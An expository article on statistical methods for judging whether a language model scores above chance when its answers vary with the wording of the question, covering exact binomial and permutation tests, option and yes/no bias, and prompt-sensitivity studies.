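# Testing whether a language model beats chance when its answers change with the wording of the question

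## What does it mean to be above chance on a question that can be worded in many ways?

A language model is a program that continues text, and evaluators usually test what it knows by asking it questions and marking the answers. Many of these questions are multiple choice, because a computer can mark them without a judge. But someone who knows nothing will still get some of them right. In the long run, a guesser scores 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four. This is the chance level, the expected score of a responder whose answers carry no information about which answer is correct. An evaluator can say that a model knows something only if the model scores above that level by more than luck would explain.

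A second complication with language models is that the evaluator has to choose the wording of the question, and a model that answers correctly in one wording may answer wrongly in another. Evaluations have mostly ignored this. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, looked at several well-known benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and found that most used a single wording of the instructions for each task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated out the variation due to wording. A claim that a model is above chance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the wordings for which it is supposed to hold.

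### Queries, phrasings and samples

A query is the thing being asked, however it is worded. For example, whether gold or lead is denser is one query. "Which is denser, gold or lead?" is one phrasing of it, and "Of lead and gold, name the denser metal" is another. A sample is one answer from the model to one phrasing. Two samples from the same phrasing may differ, because a model usually picks its words at random from a set of weighted possibilities.

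In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) writes the score on a question as s = x + ε. Here x is the average score if one asked the same question an infinite number of times, as described in Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), and ε is the random variation in a particular answer. When answers are marked right or wrong, s is 1 or 0 and x is the probability of a correct answer. A model with x = 0.5 on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, yet half of its samples are correct, so one correct sample is very weak evidence that a model is above chance.

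Messing calls queries "items", phrasings "prompt variants" and samples "replications". Kishore (2026) calls phrasings "prompts" and samples "runs" in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for linguists who use language models to grade learners' writing.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much two wordings can differ and still count as phrasings of the same question. Messing requires that they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Kishore requires that the meaning stay the same, so a paraphrase that adds a criterion "is a different instrument, not a different prompt". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) is more permissive. One of its five variants for reasoning tasks tells the model to think step by step before answering, which Messing would treat as a separate factor in the design. Messing's stricter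 rule seems better for testing whether a model beats chance. If only some phrasings give the model room to reason, an average over them mixes the effect of wording with the effect of reasoning.

An evaluator can vary the wording of queries by using templates or by writing separate paraphrases for each query. Mizrahi and colleagues define a template as a string with placeholders into which the evaluator inserts each input, so one template produces a phrasing of every query. In psychologists' terms, templates applied to every query are crossed with the queries, while paraphrases written for only one query are nested within it. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) call two factors crossed when, for example, every participant responds to every face in a set, and nested when each participant has their own set, as when people rate their own friends.

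The choice between a crossed and a nested design limits what the evaluator can later claim. In a crossed design, each template is applied to every query, so each template has its own score and can be compared with the others. In a nested design, the third paraphrase of one query is unrelated to the third paraphrase of the next, so there is no overall score for "phrasing 3". The evaluator can still average over all queries and paraphrases, but a claim about which phrasing is best, or how many phrasings work, applies to one query at a time and requires repeated samples of each phrasing. An advantage of nested paraphrases is that they can reword the question itself, while templates often vary only the instructions around it.

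### The exact binomial test

In a statistical test, the evaluator tries to reject a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the model does no better than the chance level. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that such a result would be unlikely if the model were guessing.

For answers marked right or wrong the standard tool is the exact binomial test. Suppose a model gives n independent answers, each with probability p₀ of being correct under the null hypothesis. The number of correct answers, X, then follows the binomial distribution, which Weisstein, in *Binomial Test*, gives as

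P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p₀ᵏ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are the correct ones. If the model got x answers right, the p-value is the sum of these probabilities from k = x up to k = n. A small case is easy to do by hand. For ten two-option questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong under guessing. Of these, 45 have exactly eight correct answers, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so a score of eight gives p = 56/1,024, or about 0.055. A score of nine gives 11/1,024, about 0.011. The test is "exact" because it adds up the probabilities themselves, with no bell curve standing in for them.

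The sum covers only the upper end of the distribution, so the test is one-sided, which suits a claim that the model is better than chance. A two-sided test would also count scores equally far below the chance level as extreme, and with p₀ = 1/2 it would double the p-value. The evaluator should choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is at or below 0.05. If the model is guessing, such a rejection is a false positive, and this convention keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. The rate is often below 5% because scores are whole numbers. With 40 two-option answers, the lowest score that passes is 26, and a guesser scores 26 or higher about 4% of the time. In *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a test set for two language varieties spoken in Cameroon, each run produced 114 predictions with a chance level of one third. A run with 47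 correct passed (p = 0.047) and one with 46 failed (p = 0.070). In one condition, three runs on the same items with different random seeds scored 43, 50 and 44, so only the second passed.

A difference of one answer should not count for much. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar, the American Statistical Association rejects the idea that a conclusion becomes true on one side of a threshold and false on the other. The statement also cautions that a p-value measures neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the size of an effect. A p-value of 0.01 describes how well the data fit the hypothesis that the model is guessing, which is different from a 1% probability that it is guessing. A score of 22 out of 40 gives p = 0.32, while 220 out of 400, also 55%, gives p = 0.026.

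### Forty queries in ten templates

In an invented example, an evaluator puts each of 40 two-option queries into the same ten templates and takes one answer from the model for each combination. This crossed design yields 400 answers.

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 32 | 32 | 224 |
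| Out of | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 400 |

The quickest analysis pools all 400 answers. A guesser would average 200 correct, and the model has 224, or 56%. The exact binomial test with n = 400 and p₀ = 1/2 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.009. An evaluator who stopped there would report with some confidence that the model is above chance.

The calculation assumes that the 400 answers are independent, which is doubtful when each query accounts for ten of them. According to the ASA statement, a small p-value casts doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation, and the p-value alone is not enough to tell which. Even if the assumption were harmless, it would still be unclear what the evaluator had found. The model got 160 out of 320 right (50%) with the first eight templates and 64 out of 80 (80%) with the last two. The 56% is an average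 of these two very different results, and only template 5, at 55%, was close to 56%.

### Four claims

"The model is above chance" could mean at least four things here. Let π₁ to π₁₀ be the model's long-run accuracy with each template on queries like these 40. (This follows Miller in treating the queries as a sample from a larger set of similar ones.) Each claim has its own null hypothesis, which the evaluator must reject to make that claim.

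| Claim: the model is above chance… | Null hypothesis | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| on average over the phrasings tried | The mean accuracy over the ten templates is at most 1/2 | (π₁ + … + π₁₀)/10 ≤ 1/2 |
| over phrasings in general | The mean accuracy over all reasonable templates, of which these ten are a sample, is at most 1/2 | μ ≤ 1/2 |
| in its best phrasing | None of the ten templates has an accuracy above 1/2 | max πⱼ ≤ 1/2 |
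| in at least u phrasings | Fewer than u of the ten templates have an accuracy above 1/2 | number of πⱼ > 1/2 is at most u − 1 |

The pooled test comes closest to testing the claim about the average over the phrasings tried. That claim covers only these ten templates. An evaluator who had written only the first eight would have found an average of 50%, and the average over ten doesn't show how the model would do on an eleventh.

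Official guidance on evaluation draws a distinction much like the one between the templates tried and templates in general. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards agency's guidance in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the questions in a given set, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the two may be similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in which questions went into the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly on one measure and not on the other. NIST draws the distinction for questions, but it applies equally to phrasings. Kishore illustrates it with simulated grades from three models. For the same grades, a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 is .93 if the three models represent capable models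 in general, and .98 if the claim is only about those three. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim, and asks researchers to say which claim they are making.

The claim about the best phrasing requires the model to beat chance with at least one template. It is the u = 1 case of the claim about at least u phrasings, while u = 10 would require the model to beat chance with every template. For values in between, the evaluator has to choose u, preferably in advance. Mizrahi and colleagues plot a similar measure, the share of paraphrases with which a model's accuracy exceeds 5%, though 5% is a fixed threshold and not a chance level.

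The claim about the average implies the claim about the best phrasing, because if the average accuracy over ten templates is above one half, the accuracy on at least one template must be too. The converse is false, since a model with an accuracy of 80% on one template and 45% on the other nine has an average of 48.5%. A large u does not guarantee an average above one half either, since nine templates at 51% and one at 20% average 47.9%.

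### Who needs which claim

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the measure should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. They recommend the average over phrasings to developers presenting a new model, because it reflects how well the model performs across different wordings. They recommend the best phrasing to someone building a product around one fixed instruction, since the product will never use other wordings. By the same reasoning, one phrasing that brings out a new ability may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether the ability exists. An evaluator who wants to know what the public will get from a model, in unplanned wordings, needs the claim about phrasings in general.

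Researchers who try to remove knowledge from a model, a procedure known as unlearning, want the model to score at chance instead. Following common practice, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses four-option questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark, puts them in standardized prompts, and treats accuracy closer to 25% as a sign of more successful forgetting. That accuracy applies only to the standard wording. Someone looking for a hazardous answer can try other wordings, so safety depends on whether any wording still produces it.

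The 25% target also has problems. *SHRED* (2026) found that removing WMDP's accompanying texts should bring a model down to chance only under an assumption that holds weakly, because many of the questions depend on knowledge that isn't in those texts. A score near chance also may not last. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two versions of the model Zephyr that had scored near chance on the targeted questions after unlearning gained 27 and 28 percentage points when the researchers trained them further.

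## What would a model score if it did not know the answer?

The chance levels of 50% and 25% assume a guesser who picks each option equally often, but language models rarely do. When guessing, a model may favor "yes", the letter A, or whichever option comes last. If the answer it favors is also correct more often than the others, the model will score above those levels by guessing alone.

### The chance-level formula

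Suppose there are m possible labels, such as "yes" and "no" or A to D. Let qⱼ be the share of queries to which the model gives label j, and kⱼ the share for which label j is correct. If the model's answers carry no information about the key, the two are independent, so the model correctly gives label j on a share qⱼ × kⱼ of the queries. Adding this up over the labels gives the expected score:

chance level = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₘkₘ

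For example, suppose "yes" is correct for 70% of the queries, and a model with no knowledge of the answers says "yes" 90% of the time. Its "yes" answers are right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the queries and its "no" answers on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so it scores 66%.

For a guesser who picks uniformly, every qⱼ is 1/m. The sum is then (k₁ + … + kₘ)/m, which equals 1/m because the shares add up to 1. So a uniform guesser scores 1/m however unbalanced the key is. By the same algebra, if the key is balanced, a guesser who ignores the content scores 1/m on average, however strongly they favor some options. Evaluators can usually balance the key, even though they can't control which options a model favors.

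The correction can affect whether a model seems to know something. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges, but not the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 29.2% right on nearly 8,000 items, which is too far above 25% to be explained by sampling error. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items, so a model with the same habit and no knowledge would be expected to score 28.7%.

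Habit could also explain the scores in the invented example, where the model got 32 out of 40 with both template 9 and template 10. If the first option were correct for 32 of the 40 queries, a model that always chose it with those two templates would get the same scores. From here on, suppose that the evaluator balanced the key, so that each position is correct for 20 of the 40 queries in every template. A fixed preference then cannot raise the expected score above 20.

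Models also refuse, or write replies that the marking program can't read. If the evaluator marks these wrong, the shares qⱼ add up to less than 1 and the chance level falls. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, put yes/no questions to 29 models about inferences with words like "probably" and "might". DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 20.2%, but 61.5% of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no". "Yes" and "no" were each correct about half the time, so the chance level was half of the remaining 38.5%, or about 19%, not 50%. An evaluator who drops unreadable replies can keep 50% as the chance level if "yes" and "no" are still correct equally often among the remaining queries, but the score then covers only the queries the model answered, which may be easier.

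The binomial distribution assumes the same probability of success on every query, so it does not fit queries with different numbers of options, even for a uniform guesser. When the probabilities differ, the number of correct answers follows the Poisson binomial distribution, which a computer can calculate one query at a time. For example, if three queries have two, three and four options, a uniform guesser gets all of them right with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24, or 0.042. A binomial calculation with the average chance level gives 0.047.

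*Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) applies the Poisson binomial test to human conversation. It compares what speakers said with a varying number of paraphrases written by a language model. The speaker's own words were the most predictable version in 53.4% of cases, against a chance level of 16.5%.

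### Option bias in current models

Evaluators can measure position bias by moving the correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used four-option questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and moved every correct answer to A, then to B, and so on. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy differed by 56.9 points between the best and worst positions when the prompt included five examples. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 2 to 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, but 21 points in Chinese. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no gap in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering.

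*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), however, found that shuffling the options of 1,037 law school admission questions changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But these models got 98% or more of the questions right, so they rarely had to guess. When Ovcharov hid the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct option 12% of the time when it came first and 65% of the time when it came last. A model may have a large position bias that appears only on questions it can't answer, and the chance level depends on that bias.

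Yes/no questions have their own biases. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nearly 38,000 question variations and found that in English they leaned towards "no" instead. Four of the five did so even when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means agreement. In German and Polish there was no consistent pattern, so an evaluator has to measure the direction of the bias for each model and language.

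A model may answer "yes" because it favours the word, the position where the word is printed, or whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas and separated the first two preferences from the third. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and somewhat favoured the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias when Huang flipped the question from "approve" to "oppose", but with neutral labels such as A and B it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Flipping the question can therefore miss a large bias. For factual queries, an evaluator can control for all three preferences by making the proposed statement true half the time and printing "yes" first for half of the true statements and half of the false ones.

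Hasan and colleagues summarise yes/no bias with a "competence floor", which is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on those where "no" is correct. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%, and they describe the others as not exceeding chance. That standard is too strict, because a model that ignores the content would have accuracies equal to its rates of answering "yes" and "no", which add up to at most 100%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 45.5% where "yes" was correct and about 80% where "no" was. Its floor is below 50%, but its two accuracies add up to about 125%, which no fixed preference could produce.

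### The dispute over GPT-3's grammar

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were grammatical. Each model was asked about each sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time and were right 57.2% of the time. Because half the sentences were grammatical, the bias toward "yes" could not raise the overall score, and the chance level was 50%. The models scored significantly above that (p = 0.009).

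The paper's more striking finding was that accuracy on ungrammatical sentences was below chance, which it took to be 50%. The two overall percentages imply that the models were right on about 82% of the grammatical sentences and 33% of the ungrammatical ones. But the correct answer to an ungrammatical sentence is always "no", so the chance level depends on how often a model answers "no". A model that ignored the sentences and answered "no" 25.3% of the time would be right on 25.3% of the ungrammatical ones, so 33% is somewhat above chance. Dentella and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure from psychology that compares how often a respondent answers "yes" to each kind of sentence. The models' d′ was 0.63, and zero would mean that they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The 80 people who took the same test did far better on the ungrammatical sentences.

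In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied that the task also tested whether models knew what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which the model gave the higher probability. This comparison has a chance level of 50%, and a bias towards answering "yes" can't affect it. The GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where people also scored below 50%.

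Hu and colleagues also repeated the original task with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which asked for C (correct) or N (not correct). The yes bias disappeared in three of the four models. The two GPT-3 versions still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. The researchers treated about 4% of the GPT-3 replies as missing because they were unreadable.

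In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this applied different standards to humans and models, since the people had judged single sentences. The best probability cut-off they found for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences was right only 60% of the time for one GPT-3 version and 58% for the other. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should be expected to overlap, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to say such a thing. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

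In both groups' data, the models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than chance. They beat chance by about 7 percentage points when Dentella and colleagues asked them whether sentences were grammatical, and by close to the maximum of 50 points on most phenomena when Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences.

### Phrasings that are truly below chance

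Sometimes a model does worse with a phrasing than its biases can explain, because its answers are related to the correct ones but tend to be the opposite. Hasan and colleagues found a clear case with negation when they asked the same questions as "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?", and again with "invalid" and "not valid". The correct answer is the same within each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%. A likely reason is that English speakers often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, and a model that interprets it that way answers the opposite question.

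The formula can show that bias does not fully explain a score. "No" was correct for 11 of every 15 of these questions, and Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" versions. Its chance level was therefore 0.845 × 4/15 + 0.155 × 11/15, or 33.9%, almost twice its actual score. For the "incorrect" and "invalid" versions, Sonnet scored 16 points above its chance level of 62.4%, calculated the same way.

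Sonnet's score averages 48.0% across the two kinds of wording, and its chance level averages 48.1%. An evaluator who saw only these averages would conclude that Sonnet was guessing, although its answers depended on the logic of the question in both wordings. The same happened with "Does it follow that…?" and "Does it not follow that…?", on which Sonnet averaged 50% and Opus 51%.

A one-sided test can't detect when the model scores below chance on a phrasing, so it helps to also run a two-sided test on each phrasing and read some of the replies. If the wording is ambiguous, the evaluator should rewrite or drop it. The evaluator should not reverse the model's answers after seeing the scores, because that would turn any sufficiently bad result into a good one.

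### Setting the chance level in practice

The simplest precaution is to balance the answer key before running the test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, always stores the correct answer as option 1. If an evaluator forgot to shuffle the options, a model that always chose option 1 would score 100%. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested put the correct answer at D too rarely when writing questions. Random shuffling balances a key only on average, so in a small test it is better to assign the correct answer to each position equally often.

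The next step is to ask each query m times, with the correct option in each of the m positions once. If a model ignores content, its accuracy with the correct option in position j is qⱼ, the rate at which it picks that position. These accuracies add up to 1, so their mean is 1/m whatever the model's preferences. Ovcharov did this with 400 exam items and hid the questions. The four accuracies added up to 1.09 for Amazon's Nova Pro, which was not significantly above 1. They added up to 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.01 for GPT-5.6.

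Reordering the options can also improve a model's answers. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) had chosen D for 22 of 50 test questions. When the researchers asked each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote, accuracy on a separate development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, though the gain came from only two changed answers. Other formatting details can affect accuracy even when the options are rotated. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues rotated the options of questions about images and otherwise varied only details such as "A." or "(a)". The accuracy of two small GPT-5.2 models still varied by about 4 points.

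Options can give the answer away even after balancing. To check for this, the evaluator shows the model the options without the question. In Ovcharov's exam, one item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't a legal term. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% of all 11,990 items right without seeing a question. Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku could usually answer this way, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 right without the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. Whether a model could do this varied little across five wordings of the instructions.

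The 51.5% score without the questions reflects some knowledge of law, because recognising real legal language requires it. But it is the right baseline for a claim that the model can answer the questions. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% when it could see them. Evaluators have to run this check on the model they are testing, because removing the items that one model could guess did not stop a stronger model from guessing others.

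A permutation test gives a p-value that accounts for patterns in the model's answers. The evaluator keeps the model's answers fixed, randomly shuffles the correct answers among the queries, and rescores the model. Repeating this several thousand times shows what scores the model would get if its answers were unrelated to the correct ones. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real score.

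Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 70 of 100 queries, and a model answers "yes" to 90 of them and gets 72 right. A binomial test against 50% gives p below 0.00001, which is badly misleading because the correct chance level is 66%. Against 66%, the same test gives p = 0.12. The permutation test gives p = 0.039. It is more sensitive because it holds the number of "yes" answers at 90, whereas the binomial test treats all 100 results as free to vary. The evidence that the model beats chance comes from its ten "no" answers, six of which were correct, compared with an average of three under shuffling.

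If each query appears in several phrasings, the shuffle should move all the answers to a query together, because they are probably related. The same shuffles can also provide the higher baseline needed when scoring the best of several phrasings. Shuffling only among queries of the same type is safer. If "yes" is correct more often in chemistry than in history and the model answers "yes" more often in chemistry, shuffling across both subjects would make that pattern look like knowledge of the individual answers. A permutation test can't replace the check in which the questions are hidden, since options that give the answer away create a real connection between the model's answers and the key.

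### Free-form answers

When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, it can still be right by chance, because it may give a common answer, such as "Paris" for a city, whatever the question. A better baseline than zero is how often the model gives the target answer to other questions of the same kind. The chance-level formula is the same, with whole answers in place of letters.

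*Connecting the Dots* (2024) used this baseline for models trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed mathematical functions. To test whether a model had worked out that one function was x + 14, the researchers asked it to define that function. For the baseline, they asked it to define other functions, chosen at random, and counted how often it still answered x + 14. The baseline averages 1/19, or about 5%, if the model always answers with the definition of one of the 19 functions, and is lower if some replies are irrelevant. Research on the "Reversal Curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to answer that B is A, uses random names for a similar purpose.

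The researchers considered using the untrained model as the baseline, but it often refused to answer. Its score was therefore so low that almost any model that attempted an answer would have beaten it.

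## How much do answers change with the wording?

In the invented example, the model scores about 50% with eight templates and 80% with the other two. Researchers have measured gaps that large in some published studies, but in others the wording hardly affected the score. The results differ because researchers changed different things about the questions, tested different models and marked the answers differently. Some also measured average scores, while others counted how many individual answers changed.

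### Rewording, typos and formatting

In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues made an early large measurement, with about 6.5 million instances covering 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions and kept the versions that passed a manual check, which left about 200 per task. The wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of these 25 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. The main experiments used models with at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On most tasks, a reply counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

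Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions but not the instructions. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on the originals and the paraphrases. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better with the original wording than with the paraphrases, and one did worse.

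The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but whether a model beats chance depends on its score rather than its rank.

Consistency is also weak evidence that a model beats chance. Four of the 34 models had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%, probably because each always chose the same option. A model that does this is perfectly consistent, even though its answers don't depend on the questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the relationship was reversed (0.79).

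*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2026 version) separates paraphrase from other changes. The researchers made four kinds of changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind, the table gives the largest loss of average accuracy, in percentage points, from any one change.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
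| Typos, odd spacing, missing or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. Even so, a language model that checked 2,400 questions with altered words found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Paraphrasing alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.38 points and the open-weight models' scores by at most 1.2. GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4, because the loss varied so much between benchmarks.

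Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The small losses from paraphrase may be underestimates, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may standardize the language of a question and so make it easier. Questions reworded by people could be harder.

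An average over many paraphrases can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models with five kinds of rewording, such as swapping prepositions or changing active sentences to passive. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on MMLU fell by only 1.4% overall, relative to its original score. But the change of voice cut its accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%, and synonyms raised its accuracy in econometrics by 5.6%. Some of this is probably luck, because five kinds of rewording and eight subjects make 40 comparisons, and with small sets of questions the most extreme of 40 results will often be large by chance.

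### Variation caused by the marking

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from the way evaluators mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They compared conventional automatic marking with marking by another language model, which used the question and the correct answer to classify each reply as right or wrong.

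The conventional method for multiple-choice questions was likelihood scoring. The program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text and takes the most probable option as the answer, instead of reading a reply. This can go wrong when the model would have begun its reply with something other than one of the options.

Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depended heavily on the scoring method. Under likelihood scoring, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model marked the written replies, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so an evaluator who used likelihood scoring with the worst template would have concluded that Gemma was guessing.

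The marking method also affected comparisons between models. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 with conventional marking to 0.92 with the other method. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognize equivalent expressions. So conventional marking can work well if the program recognizes different forms of a correct answer.

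Messing found a similar problem on MMLU. Across four prompts that asked for a letter, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

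A low score with one template, even one at chance level, may therefore come from the marking and not from a lack of knowledge.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation. That is convincing for the average scores they measured, but less so for individual answers. When people marked a sample of the replies, 27% of the questions had right answers in some templates and wrong ones in others. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 14% even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's score was steady.

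A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change, because gains on some queries cancel losses on others. Each of the invented models below answers 100 queries in two wordings, A and B, and scores 75% with both.

| | Right in both | Right only in A | Right only in B | Wrong in both | Queries that flip | Variance within queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
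| Model 2 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| Model 3 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 67% |

The last column uses the measure from *Brittlebench*. If rᵢ is the share of wordings in which the model answers query i correctly, and r̄ is its overall accuracy, then

share of variance within queries = average of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) ÷ r̄(1 − r̄)

A query that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the numerator. In Model 2, each of the 30 queries that flip has rᵢ = 1/2 and adds 1/4, so the average over all 100 queries is 0.075. Dividing by 0.75 × 0.25 gives 40%.

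Romanou and colleagues found that this share was roughly half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are compatible with the small losses from paraphrase, because a large share of the variance can lie within queries without any change in the average. The figures combine all four kinds of change, so they do not show that paraphrase alone causes half of the variance.

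The flips in individual answers are also consistent with Messing's 2.7%, which is a share of the variance of the average score, because many of them cancel out in an average over 200 questions. An evaluator may be able to ignore such flips when measuring how well a model does overall, but not when testing whether it can answer a particular question.

Some flips would occur even if the wording had no effect. If a model had a 75% chance of answering each query correctly and was asked every query twice in the same words, one answer would be right and the other wrong for 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the queries. Model 2's 30 flips alone are therefore not evidence that it is sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* used one answer per wording, so it could not separate the effect of wording from random variation, and it describes its estimate as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

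Evaluators can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next word, as Hua and colleagues did. Most changes in the answer are then due to the wording. But as Messing points out, this setting also hides the model's uncertainty. If a model gives two answers almost equal probability, a trivial change of wording may change which one it chooses.

### Testing whether templates differ by more than luck

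Scores from different templates vary by chance, and the gap between the best and the worst grows with the number of templates. In the invented example, each of the ten templates is scored on only 40 answers. With so few, even if all the templates had the same accuracy and every answer were independent, the best would beat the worst by about 24 percentage points on average. The actual gap is 35 points, from 18 correct answers for the worst template to 32 for the best.

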